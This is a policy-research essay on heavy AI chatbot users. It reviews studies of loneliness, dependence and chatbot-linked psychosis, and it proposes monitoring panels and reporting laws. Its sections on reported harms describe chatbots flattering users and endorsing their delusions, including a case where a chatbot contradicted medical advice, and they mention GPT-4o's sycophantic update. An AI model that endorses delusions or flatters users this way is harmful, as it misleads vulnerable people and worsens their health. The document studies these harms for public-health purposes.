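OpenAI used automated classifiers to examine more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as expressions of loneliness, requests for support or the use of pet names. It focused on Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to ChatGPT aloud. It defined "heavy users" as anyone who, on any single day, was among the top 1,000 senders of voice messages. ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users by early 2025, so this was an extreme group, though it could include people whose use was unusually high on only one day.

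Heavy users showed every sign of emotional involvement more often than randomly chosen voice users, but most showed hardly any. When OpenAI looked at about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the signs appeared regularly only in the top tenth, and a few people showed them in more than half of their conversations. A researcher who assumes that people are attached to the chatbot because they send it many messages will therefore usually be wrong. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) points out that an average across all users could easily miss such a small group.

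OpenAI also followed heavy users for up to three months. Most did not become noticeably more or less emotional in their conversations, although small numbers changed in each direction. This overall stability is consistent with Hicke and Tomlinson's later finding that Copilot users' habits tend to persist.

In November 2024 OpenAI also invited both groups to answer a short survey, and received 4,076 responses. Heavy users and other users gave surprisingly similar answers. Heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to say that a change in its voice or personality would upset them, but only a minority of either group thought of it as a friend. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, and the survey appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website, so it would have missed people who talked to ChatGPT only on a phone.

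### What the trial randomised, and what it did not

MIT's part of the project was a four-week trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished, and asked them to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal topics, impersonal topics or no set topic).

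Because participants were randomly assigned a version of ChatGPT, the trial could show whether one version was better for people than another. Fang and colleagues, who report the trial in full, found no significant differences between versions. An earlier summary by Phang and colleagues had said that voice users did better than text users after adjusting for how long people talked. That comparison is hard to trust, because the version people received may have affected how long they talked. The engaging voice with no set topic was the most common combination among the tenth of participants who used ChatGPT most. Comparing voice and text users who spent equal time on ChatGPT may therefore mean comparing different kinds of people, which random assignment is meant to prevent.

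On average, participants were less lonely at the end of the four weeks and spent less time with other people. Because every group used ChatGPT, the study cannot show whether it caused either change.

The result that seemed most worrying was that people who spent longer on ChatGPT ended up lonelier and saw less of other people. The heaviest-using tenth, about 98 people, also became significantly more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and reported more problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, so comparing heavy and light users has the same weakness here as in HomeNet. A participant whose relationship ended in the second week, for example, might have talked to ChatGPT for hours and felt lonely because of the breakup.

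The researchers measured loneliness before the trial, which helps rule out existing differences. But they first measured dependence and problematic use at the end of the first week, so any change during that week would have been included in the baseline. OpenAI said the links with longer use did not prove cause and effect and should be studied further.

### Two weeks without AI

Randomising AI use itself is a better test. Zhao and colleagues ran such a test between May and July 2026 with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and were willing to give up AI assistants for $40 a week. They randomly assigned 306 to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI websites and checked people's ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from any device.

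Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group than in the one-day group. This is a small effect, about the size of the improvement in well-being when people left Facebook for four weeks in 2018. People in the two-week group also met others in person more often and felt better supported. Their mood, general well-being and time spent working did not measurably change.

The participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity rather than companionship. Productivity was the most frequent purpose for 84% of them, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. Zhao and colleagues think that AI removes small occasions for contact, such as asking a relative for a recipe or thinking through a problem with a colleague. When they asked the two-week group how their social lives had changed, about 8% of the answers mentioned turning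 to people for things they would otherwise have got from AI. Another 19% described seeking out more contact in general, while 42% reported little or no change. If this explanation is right, a chatbot can make people slightly lonelier even if they never confide in it.

The result is uncertain for several reasons. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the end, compared with 14% of the two-week group. The one-day group could earn $5.71 for staying off AI, while the two-week group could earn $80. The result held when the researchers adjusted for the difference in dropout, but no adjustment can fully replace the missing answers. Nearly one in five of those who finished in the two-week group had used AI anyway, which probably made the effect look smaller than it was. Participants also knew which group they were in, and people who have just made an effort to live without AI may be inclined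 to notice the benefits.

Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group was still less lonely, by 0.16 standard deviations. They said they were using AI less than the other group, but the ChatGPT records that some of them shared showed no clear difference. They may have kept asking people for help after the break ended. Some of the effect may also have come from taking part in the experiment rather than from going without AI.

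### Tenure, daily use and two opposite forecasts

People who had used ChatGPT the longest benefited most from the break, while those who used it for more minutes a day benefited no more than others. At first sight, this suggests that researchers looking for early warnings should pay less attention to people who use AI all day and more to people who have used it for years.

The effect of tenure has two possible explanations, which lead to different forecasts. AI may become a bigger part of people's routines over time, so that they gradually stop asking others for help. In that case, people who joined in 2026 will be more affected in 2029 than they are now, and current averages understate the future effect. Alternatively, people who signed up in 2022 and 2023 may differ from later users, perhaps by being quicker to replace a colleague with a chatbot. Later users would then never become as affected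 as early users, and a forecast based on early users would be too pessimistic. Zhao and colleagues randomised who took a break, but participants had chosen when to open an account, so the experiment cannot show which explanation is right. Repeating it in a few years with people who joined in 2026 would help to distinguish them.

The lack of any difference by daily use is also weaker evidence than it looks. Participants estimated their own daily use, and errors as large as those EverQuest II players made in estimating their hours can hide a real relationship. Most people remember roughly when they opened an account more easily than how many minutes they spend on it. The experiment also excluded anyone who used ChatGPT for less than 15 minutes a day, so it cannot show whether very light use is harmless. The finding is, however, consistent with the large Facebook and Instagram experiment, in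 which heavy users did not gain significantly more from leaving than light users.

### How quickly attitudes change

Some changes in how people see chatbots may take only days. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked 992 people to talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot with memory of earlier sessions, one with a profile of them from a long questionnaire, or one with no information about them.

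Personalisation made no detectable difference to how close people felt to the chatbot, although the researchers had expected that it might. Closeness rose with each session in all three groups, as did people's opinion of how competent and useful the chatbot was. But people whose chatbot remembered them disclosed more personal information as the days went by, although they did not report doing so.

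Early ChatGPT users had no memory feature, but their experience may still indicate how close later users will feel to chatbots that know their history. Memory seems to affect closeness less than coming back every day does. Five days is too short to be sure, however, because a chatbot has little to remember after four conversations.

Participants who talked to the chatbot with a memory, or to the one that knew nothing about them, were also less comfortable asking other people for advice at the end of the week than at the start. This would fit Zhao and colleagues' explanation for loneliness. But the study had no group without a chatbot, so some of these changes may have come from getting used to the task or from spending a week thinking about relationships. The changes might also fade, as early enthusiasm for a warm chatbot did over four weeks in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

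### What people use it for

People's reasons for using AI might predict who will have trouble with it better than the hours they spend on it. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (Suh, Hadley and Saha, 2026) followed up 114 adults who had taken part in an experiment in the summer of 2024. At the end of the experiment, they reported how much they used AI to get things done, for entertainment, for company or to escape from their problems. A year later, they answered questions about problematic use, such as whether AI interfered with their sleep or their tasks.

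All four motives predicted more problematic use a year later. People who had reported any wish for company or escape scored about half a point higher on a five-point scale than those who had reported none. The study could not establish that any one motive was a stronger predictor than another. People who mainly wanted to get things done were also at greater risk if they felt that motive strongly.

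Suh and colleagues then examined what might connect the motives with later problematic use. Using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties accounted for 77% of the link between social motives and problematic use, while frequency of use accounted for 22%. For the motive of escaping problems, the figures were 52% and 17%. This suggests that emotional use is a much better warning sign than frequent use.

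However, the comparison makes emotional use look like a better warning sign of problematic use than it is. The researchers measured emotional use, frequency and problematic use in the same survey, so none could have given advance warning of the others. The questionnaire on problematic use also counts turning to the technology to relieve bad feelings as a symptom, as do the gaming disorder criteria that inspired it. People who use AI to manage their feelings will therefore score higher partly by definition.

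A fairer test uses only what the researchers knew in the summer of 2024. Problematic use in 2025 had a correlation of 0.55 with overall motivation for using AI a year earlier, and 0.22 with how often people had used AI before the original experiment. On this evidence, asking people why they use AI predicted problematic use better than asking how often. But both figures come from a small group, and a single question about frequency is a crude measure of heavy use.

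Serious problems were also rare. Only seven of the 114 scored above the middle of the scale, so the study mostly explains small differences among people with few problems. People who dropped out before the follow-up were more impulsive and more likely to have reported a mental health condition, so the worst cases may be missing. Nobody measured problematic use in 2024, so some participants may already have had the problem when they described their motives.

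The original experiment included a randomised comparison that points the other way. For five weeks in 2024, the researchers asked some participants to talk to an AI about personal struggles, stress and similar matters for at least ten minutes a day, while others carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. The groups had only 69 and 45 people, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect, but it does not support the idea that a period of emotional use leads to dependence.

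In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) asked 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 what it was like to depend on AI. About a quarter said they felt dependent, yet they did not score as dependent on existing questionnaires. They described using AI constantly, handing tasks over to it and feeling their own abilities weaken. In this group, feeling dependent was more closely associated with frequent use than with using AI to manage feelings, and the typical dependent user mildly disagreed that they used it for that purpose. Researchers who measure dependence with questionnaires based on those for gambling and gaming could therefore overlook the problem that young heavy users report.

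### Heavy users at work

For many heavy users, AI's main effect may be on how well they do their jobs. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that people who had used Claude for longer had successful conversations more often. This might mean that people learn to use AI well, and that beginners will eventually do as well as experienced users do now. But Anthropic warned that selection could explain some of the gap, since early users may have already been more skilled, and people who get poor results tend to leave.

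Selection alone could make experienced users more successful than newcomers. Suppose that half of all new users succeed in 80% of their conversations and the other half in 60%, and that the second half give up within six months. Newcomers will average 70% and veterans 80%, although nobody has learned anything. When Hicke and Tomlinson followed the same Copilot users over time, they found almost no improvement, which suggests that selection may account for much of the gap. Claude's users may well differ, since many use it for programming, where practice probably helps more than it does with looking things up.

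Anthropic has also studied its own staff, who are among the earliest and heaviest users. In 2025 it surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they said they used Claude in about 60% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. Some worried about losing skills they no longer practised, and some now asked Claude questions they would once have asked a colleague. The company suggested that their experience might foreshadow changes elsewhere, but acknowledged that its staff were in an unusually privileged position.

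The productivity figure deserves the least weight. These people build the product, get new versions early and work in software, where AI has been most useful. They were also judging their own performance. In early 2025, the evaluation group METR ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers, who believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but there is no reason to think people have become better at estimating their own speed.

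The staff's comments about coworkers are more interesting because they resemble what Zhao and colleagues later found among ordinary ChatGPT users. Other firms could also check whether their employees ask each other fewer questions, without relying on anyone's estimate of their own productivity. It is unclear whether such a change would matter as much elsewhere. A trainee nurse who asks Claude instead of a colleague on the ward may lose much of their training, whereas a programmer who asks it about an error message may lose only a pleasant chat.

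### The four tests, with the outcome still unknown

Researchers can compare what early users of television or Facebook reported with what happened later, but for general assistants they can only assess how accurate the forecast looks so far.

Loneliness is the one outcome for which there is now reasonable evidence on the direction of the effect. Daily ChatGPT users became slightly less lonely when they stopped for two weeks, and in the MIT trial heavier use correlated with more loneliness. The evidence suggests little change in mood or general well-being. No experiment has yet shown what happens to people who start using a general assistant, because the MIT trial had no group without one.

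The size of the effect on ordinary users is much less certain. It can't be estimated by scaling down the loneliness of the heaviest tenth in the MIT trial in proportion to hours, because Zhao and colleagues found no relationship between daily use and the benefit of a break. No one yet knows whether the effect will grow over years of use. These studies are also too small to measure rare but severe harm. If AI seriously harmed one user in a thousand, a trial of 625 people would have less than an even chance of including a single case.

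The early research may have concentrated on the wrong kind of effect. OpenAI and MIT looked for attachment, which turned out to be rare, while a later experiment found an effect among people who mostly used ChatGPT for practical tasks. The evidence includes almost no children, as was true of the early research on Facebook. It also omits effects on people who do not use AI, such as an aunt who gets fewer calls because a relative asks a chatbot instead.

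The timing of the research is better than it was for any earlier technology except the home internet and perhaps companion apps. OpenAI and MIT published their warning just over two years after ChatGPT's release, and a randomised test of giving up AI followed within another two years. But adoption has been even faster, with ChatGPT's weekly users roughly tripling between the two studies. The versions used in the MIT trial are already out of date.

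## How policymakers could monitor heavy AI users

Most experiments on ChatGPT so far have followed one group of people for a few weeks. A government that wants earlier and better warnings would have to measure the same things every year while AI and its users change. The best tool is a panel of several thousand people, with small experiments inside it. A panel can detect modest changes that affect many people, but it is nearly useless for severe harms that affect fewer than one user in a thousand. Governments can study those harms only with hospital records, company data and individual reports.

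### Building a panel

Researchers should draw the panel at random from the whole adult population, including people who never use AI. They should also recruit a separate sample of teenagers, whom most earlier studies left out. Random selection keeps researchers from mistaking keen volunteers for typical users. Opower's early trials showed that a large sample can't replace random selection.

A random sample contains few heavy users. Pew found that 4% of American adults use chatbots almost constantly, so a sample of 4,000 would include about 160 of them. Researchers could find 1,000 more constant users by briefly questioning another 25,000 adults. Adding them would bring the panel to 5,000, with enough constant users to study heavy use in detail. Analysts would give each constant user about a seventh as much weight as other panel members so that the extra people don't distort national averages.

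Participants should answer questions about loneliness, mood, sleep and friendships when they join, and at least twice a year after that. If some of today's light users become heavy users in 2028, researchers will know how lonely they were in 2027 and won't mistake a difference that existed before the heavy use for an effect of AI. Researchers can't collect this baseline from people who are already heavy users, but governments can partly make up for it by adding questions about AI to surveys that began before ChatGPT. Understanding Society, for example, has followed British households since 2009 and asks about mental health.

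New people should join the panel every year, especially people who have just started using AI. Researchers could then do what HomeNet could not, and compare people in their first year of AI use in 2027 with people in their first year in 2030, who would have the same experience but different chatbots. Some ambiguity would remain, because the dates are tied together:

> years of use = year of survey − year of starting

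If people who start using chatbots in 2030 become lonelier than those who started in 2027 did, the newer chatbots may be worse, or people who start later may be more vulnerable. The answers people gave before they started help separate these explanations, but not completely.

The panel also has to keep participants who find it dull. HomeNet lost its offline control group because the participants got bored, so the panel should pay non-users as much as users. Researchers should also keep following people who stop using AI.

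Survey panel members who agree could share their usage records, which researchers would link to their survey answers to correct for faulty memories. The records would need to cover several chatbots and devices, or someone who switched from ChatGPT to Claude would seem to have quit using AI. People with embarrassing conversations may refuse to share them, but since everyone answers the same questionnaires, researchers can at least check how those who refuse differ from those who agree.

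None of this establishes cause and effect without random assignment, so the panel also needs a yearly deactivation experiment like the one by Zhao and colleagues. They offered people $80 to go two weeks without AI, and paying 300 people that amount would cost only $24,000. But researchers would need about 3,100 people for a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of 0.10 standard deviations, or perhaps half as many if they also measured everyone beforehand. Combining five yearly experiments of 600 people each could establish the average effect, but would not show whether it had grown slightly from one year to the next.

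Some of the experiments should give randomly chosen non-users a free subscription to show what happens when people start using AI. Others should ask whole friendship groups or school classes to stop together, which would capture some of the effects that researchers miss when they ask one person at a time to stop.

### What to measure besides hours

Hours of use are easy to count, but they have been a weak guide to harm. In the studies by Zhao and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues, how long people had been using AI and their reasons for using it were more informative than how much they used it. The panel should therefore record when each person started, which takes one question, and what they use AI for, because hours alone don't distinguish fixing a spreadsheet from discussing a fear that the neighbours are spies.

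To distinguish loss of control from enthusiasm, the questionnaire should ask whether someone has tried to cut down on AI use and failed, and whether they have missed work, school or sleep because of it. To measure time with other people, researchers could ask who a person spoke to yesterday and who they last asked for help with a problem. If people are taking small requests to AI instead of to friends and colleagues, these answers could change well before anyone reports feeling lonely.

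Two surveys a year are too few to catch some problems in time. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (Morrin, Au Yeung and colleagues, 2026) describes a minority of users who drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It lists compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people among the less obvious harms that may come before a more serious decline. If a panel member's records showed that their use had tripled or moved into the small hours, the researchers could send a short questionnaire that week. They would also need a plan for helping anyone whose answers suggested danger.

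### Why a panel cannot see rare harms

OpenAI has estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Suppose all 5,000 panel members used ChatGPT every week and the researchers caught every case. In a typical week they would find:

> 5,000 × 0.0007 = 3.5 cases

If the true rate doubled, the researchers would expect seven cases, but chance would produce seven or more about one time in fifteen even if the rate hadn't changed. To keep false alarms below 5%, they would have to wait for eight cases before raising the alarm. They would then miss a real doubling about 60% of the time, even if they knew the normal rate exactly.

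Two surveys would each need about 33,000 weekly users to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a doubling between them. Detecting a rise of one-fifth would take more than 600,000 in each. Recruiting extra heavy users does not solve the problem, because even if constant users were ten times as likely as others to have these symptoms, the 1,160 in the panel would include only about eight cases.

The questionnaire's false positives could far outnumber the real cases. If it wrongly flagged 1% of healthy people, it would add 50 false cases to the three or four real ones.

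Hospital records cover far more people. For *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched notes from December 2022 to April 2026 at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among 215,712 patients who had received mental health care, they found 28 (0.013%) whose psychotic symptoms had worsened with chatbot use. Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode. The chatbot seemed to have amplified existing or emerging symptoms in most cases, and to have triggered symptoms in previously healthy people in only three.

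The Vanderbilt figure and OpenAI's 0.07% measure different things, although Bergson and colleagues write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's. OpenAI's is the share of ordinary users showing possible symptoms in one week, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt figure is the share of psychiatric patients, over more than three years, for whom a clinician noted that a chatbot had made things worse. Many clinicians probably never asked about chatbots. Bergson and colleagues recommend asking routinely, which would make such records much more useful. At the same rate, a hundred hospitals like Vanderbilt would record about 830 cases a year, enough to notice a rise of one-fifth. In the first few years, though, the count would rise simply because more clinicians were asking.

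### What OpenAI's estimates can show

AI companies have the largest samples. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the totals at 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. These totals cannot be added together because some people showed more than one kind of sign.

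The disclosure was valuable because nobody outside the company could have produced it. It gave hospitals and regulators a rough idea of scale, and showed that even a very small percentage of users could be a lot of people. But it did not show that ChatGPT had caused any of these problems. Roughly one person in 4,000 develops a psychotic disorder each year, so if ChatGPT's users are typical, about 300,000 of its 1.2 billion weekly users would develop one each year even if chatbots were harmless.

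False positives could also make up much of the total. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some to catch enough real cases, and compares this to screening for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. At a rate of 0.07%, the system would flag 700 of every million users. If it wrongly flagged only one healthy user in 2,000, about 500 of those 700 would be mistakes. OpenAI did not publish its error rates.

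Policymakers can't convert a weekly figure into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people show signs each week. The yearly figure is also about 0.07% if they are the same people, but about 3.6% if they are different people every week. Signs are also easier to detect in heavy users, because someone who sends a hundred messages a day gives the system far more chances to detect them than someone who sends one. So the estimate could rise as people use ChatGPT more, even if nobody's mental health changes.

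A leading indicator requires repeated estimates, because a single one cannot show change. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users and new safety features but gave no new prevalence figures. OpenAI had already warned that later measurements might not be comparable with the first ones. Whenever it changes its detection methods, it could run the old and new ones on the same week of conversations to make the figures comparable. Breaking the figures down by age, length of time as a user and amount of use would show whether heavy users are at greater risk, which is what governments most need to know.

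OpenAI also reported that its updated model gave 65% to 80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards in these kinds of conversations. This is good evidence that ChatGPT's behavior changed, though the clinicians who graded responses agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. It doesn't show whether users were any better off afterwards, which a panel with linked records could help to determine.

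### Reports without a denominator

People harmed by a chatbot, and their families, sometimes report it. The Human Line Project, a support group, collected such reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the people affected and 90 from relatives, partners and others. Clinicians judged that 102 described delusions. The most common theme was a belief that the AI was conscious. In about half of the 102, the chatbot had reportedly endorsed the person's beliefs. Four reports described a death by suicide.

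Nobody knows how many people used chatbots in the same way and came to no harm, so these numbers cannot be used to estimate the risk to users. The 55% with delusions is a share of the people who filled in a form about harm. ChatGPT was involved in 68% of the reports, but it also has the most users, so this does not show that it is more dangerous than its rivals. The researchers could not verify the accounts, and they describe their findings as a preliminary safety signal.

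Such reports can still reveal a problem. In 1961 doctors noticed that mothers of babies with severely shortened limbs had taken the drug thalidomide. A few reports were enough to raise the alarm because the deformity was otherwise extremely rare. Psychosis is much more common, so reports of it in chatbot users need more supporting evidence before anyone can conclude that a chatbot was the cause.

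Among the 86 reports that gave a date, the harm mostly began between April and September 2025. In April, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with and flatter people, and ChatGPT gained memory across conversations. The timing could fit harm from one of these changes, but it also fits a simpler explanation, mentioned by Morrin and colleagues, that more people were using chatbots. The form opened in August 2025, so recent events may also have been fresher in people's minds. OpenAI could test the sycophancy explanation by checking whether signs of delusion rose among people who received the update and fell after the company withdrew it.

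Only 42 of the 185 reports mentioned intensive use, although the form had no standard way of recording it, so monitoring only the heaviest users might miss many cases. Relatives and friends were far more likely than the affected people to report that the person had lost insight into their condition. Researchers could therefore ask each panel member to nominate someone who knows them well to answer a few questions once a year.

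A single case can be informative if a record of the conversation survives. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties who came to a London emergency department. Excerpts from his chats appeared to show the chatbot supporting his delusions and contradicting medical advice. Drugs had brought on the episode, so the case is weak evidence that chatbots cause psychosis, but it is much stronger evidence of a fault in the chatbot. The developer could try to reproduce and fix that fault without knowing how common it was.

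### Friends as an early warning

Epidemiologists can find people who are likely to be affected early by asking a random group to name their friends. In *Social Network Sensors for Early Detection of Contagious Outbreaks*, Christakis and Fowler (2010) followed 744 Harvard students during the 2009 flu epidemic, of whom 319 were chosen at random and 425 had been named as friends by members of the random group. Based on diagnoses by medical staff, flu spread through the friends 13.9 days earlier than through the random group.

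The method works because popular people appear on more lists of friends. If people have μ friends on average, and the variance in the number of friends is σ², then:

> average number of friends that a friend has = μ + σ²/μ

Suppose half of a college's students have two friends and half have ten. The students have six friends on average, with a variance of 16, so the people they name as friends have about 8.7 on average. People with more friends have more chances to catch the flu early. Researchers can find these people by asking students to name their friends, without mapping the whole network. They can't just ask students how popular they are, because students who rated themselves as popular did not fall ill significantly earlier.

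The warning was much shorter, only 3.2 days, when students reported their own symptoms. This is discouraging for research on AI, which would rely heavily on questionnaires.

The method could still help with habits that people pick up from one another, such as a craze for a role-play app at a school. Garcia-Herranz, Moro and colleagues (2014), in *Using Friends as Sensors to Detect Global-Scale Contagious Outbreaks*, got about a week's warning of new hashtags on Twitter. Comparing friends with a random group would also help explain why a habit was growing. Christakis and Fowler point out that the random group shows the general trend, and the gap between the groups shows how much is spreading through personal contact. If OpenAI released a new feature to everybody overnight, both groups would change together and the friends would give no warning.

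Behaviour can also spread differently from flu. Students whose friends did not know one another tended to catch flu earlier because they had links to many separate groups. But in an online experiment in 2010, the sociologist Damon Centola found that a health behaviour spread further and faster through tightly knit groups, because people were more likely to join after several contacts had. If people start confiding in a chatbot only once most of their close friends do, the students with links to many groups may not be the first. *Disease Surveillance on Complex Social Networks* adds that even for diseases, which people are best to watch depends on the network, how fast the disease spreads and what officials want to know.

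Sampling people whom others name as friends could fail badly for companion apps, because the people most at risk may have few friends and so would rarely be named. Such a sample would have underrepresented Replika's early users, and officials might have concluded that nobody was becoming attached to chatbots.

### What the law provides

Several of the laws discussed here give governments or researchers some of the information they need, though none would create a panel like the one above. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) requires companies that offer companion chatbots to report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027. They must describe their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts and say how many times they referred a user to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. The office will publish data from the reports.

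The law does not require companies to report how many people used the chatbot, and it limits the reports to the items it lists. If a company's referrals double from 10,000 to 20,000, it may have twice as many users, its users may be in more distress, or its software may have become better at detecting distress. One person could also account for dozens of referrals. Adding the number of active users and the number of different people referred would resolve much of this ambiguity without identifying anyone. The definition of a companion chatbot is also unclear. It covers any system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, which might include ChatGPT, but exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service and productivity.

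In September 2026 California enacted a second law, SB 1119. Lecher's *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (2026) reports that the law limits how long minors can talk to chatbots, requires safety plans, and makes companies alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. OpenAI supported it. According to LegiScan's *CA SB1119* (2026), the version the Assembly passed on 31 August amended a section of the earlier law other than the one on reporting, so the reporting requirement still lacked a denominator.

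An earlier draft of SB 1119 would have done more for research. It included annual independent audits and a process for giving qualified researchers anonymised audit data, according to the Assembly Committee on Judiciary's June analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). Business groups objected in CalChamber's *Coalition Letter on CA SB 1119* (2026) that there were too few auditors and that sharing audits could expose sensitive business information. Another version, which CalMatters summarises, let the state's Attorney General obtain a confidential audit report "for cause".

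The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, can demand information that companies would not publish. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and the developer of Character.AI, to explain how they measure and limit harm to children and teenagers from companion chatbots. Their answers could reveal how they define harm and what they already know. But the inquiry is a one-off study, and a similar one into social media and video companies took almost four years, from December 2020 to September 2024. At that pace, a report on chatbots would appear in 2029 and describe products from 2025.

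The European Union gives researchers the strongest formal rights to company data. Its Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request internal data from these companies to study risks that include harm to mental well-being. However, the EU adopted the law a month before ChatGPT came out, and its categories don't fit chatbots well. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search feature had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, but companies only have to share data from services that the European Commission has designated. If the Commission designated only the search feature, researchers might be unable to study the personal conversations that matter most.

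China's internet regulator proposed that companies do most of the monitoring. Its draft rules on human-like AI, published in December 2025, would require companies to assess users' emotions and dependence, intervene when they find signs of addiction or extreme distress, and remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Services with at least a million registered users would need a security assessment. Monitoring on this scale could find rare harms that a panel would miss, but it would also require companies to judge the mental state of everyone who talks to their chatbots, whether or not they had agreed to it.

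### Privacy and control of the data

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and crimes, and if they think an official might read these conversations, some will stop asking for help. A voluntary panel avoids most of this danger, but participants' chats also contain details about other people who have not agreed to share them. Software on the participant's own device could sort conversations into categories, such as schoolwork or emotional support, and send researchers only the totals. Researchers could not check the sorting from the totals alone, so a few participants would have to let someone read a sample of their conversations.

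Companies will still hold most of the evidence on rare harms, and they decide what to count and when to publish. Outsiders learned of Meta's abandoned deactivation study only through a lawsuit. A regulator could reduce this problem by setting the definitions in advance and requiring publication on fixed dates, whatever the results. Independent researchers could then check a sample of the conversations under strict confidentiality. Business groups' concern about trade secrets is fair, but it doesn't apply to the number of users in distress.

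### When the evidence justifies acting

A monitoring system will produce false alarms. If researchers test 20 outcomes in five groups of users, they make 100 comparisons, and about five will look significant by chance. They should announce beforehand which few results would count as a warning, and check any surprising result in the next year's group of new users.

Waiting for that check can also do harm. A year's delay is tolerable if the suspected harm is a little more loneliness, which people can recover from. But if one ChatGPT user in 10,000 suffered something irreversible each year, 120,000 people would be harmed during that delay. The standard of proof should therefore depend on how severe the harm is and how much damage acting wrongly would do.

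A public warning has few downsides, provided that it states the size of the effect and how uncertain it is. It would be justified if, in two successive groups of new users, people became worse off after their use rose, or if a good experiment found harm. Zhao and colleagues found that people became slightly less lonely without AI. That finding is just about enough to justify telling the public and certainly enough to justify repeating the experiment, but not enough to justify limiting how long adults can use ChatGPT.

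Changing a chatbot's design often requires less evidence about users, because the fault may be visible in the conversations. If a model repeatedly tells people with delusions that they are right, its developer should correct this without waiting for an estimate of how common the problem is. When a change could take away something people value, as when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the developer should first test it on randomly chosen users and measure how they feel weeks later.

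Restrictions need the most evidence, because they also affect people who benefit from chatbots. Before limiting adults' use, a government should have experimental evidence of serious harm in the group it wants to restrict, and some reason to think the restriction will work. Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, for example, barely changed how much most children used the platforms. For children, a lower standard of evidence is reasonable when the possible harm is death or psychosis, but the government should collect the missing evidence once the rule is in force.

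California's time limits for minors, for example, may do little good, because the evidence so far gives little reason to think that hours are the main problem. The state could find out by surveying teenagers in California and in states without such limits, before and after the limits take effect, about sleep, friendships and loss of control as well as time online. Lawmakers could also give the limits an expiry date, so that they have to look at the results before renewing them.
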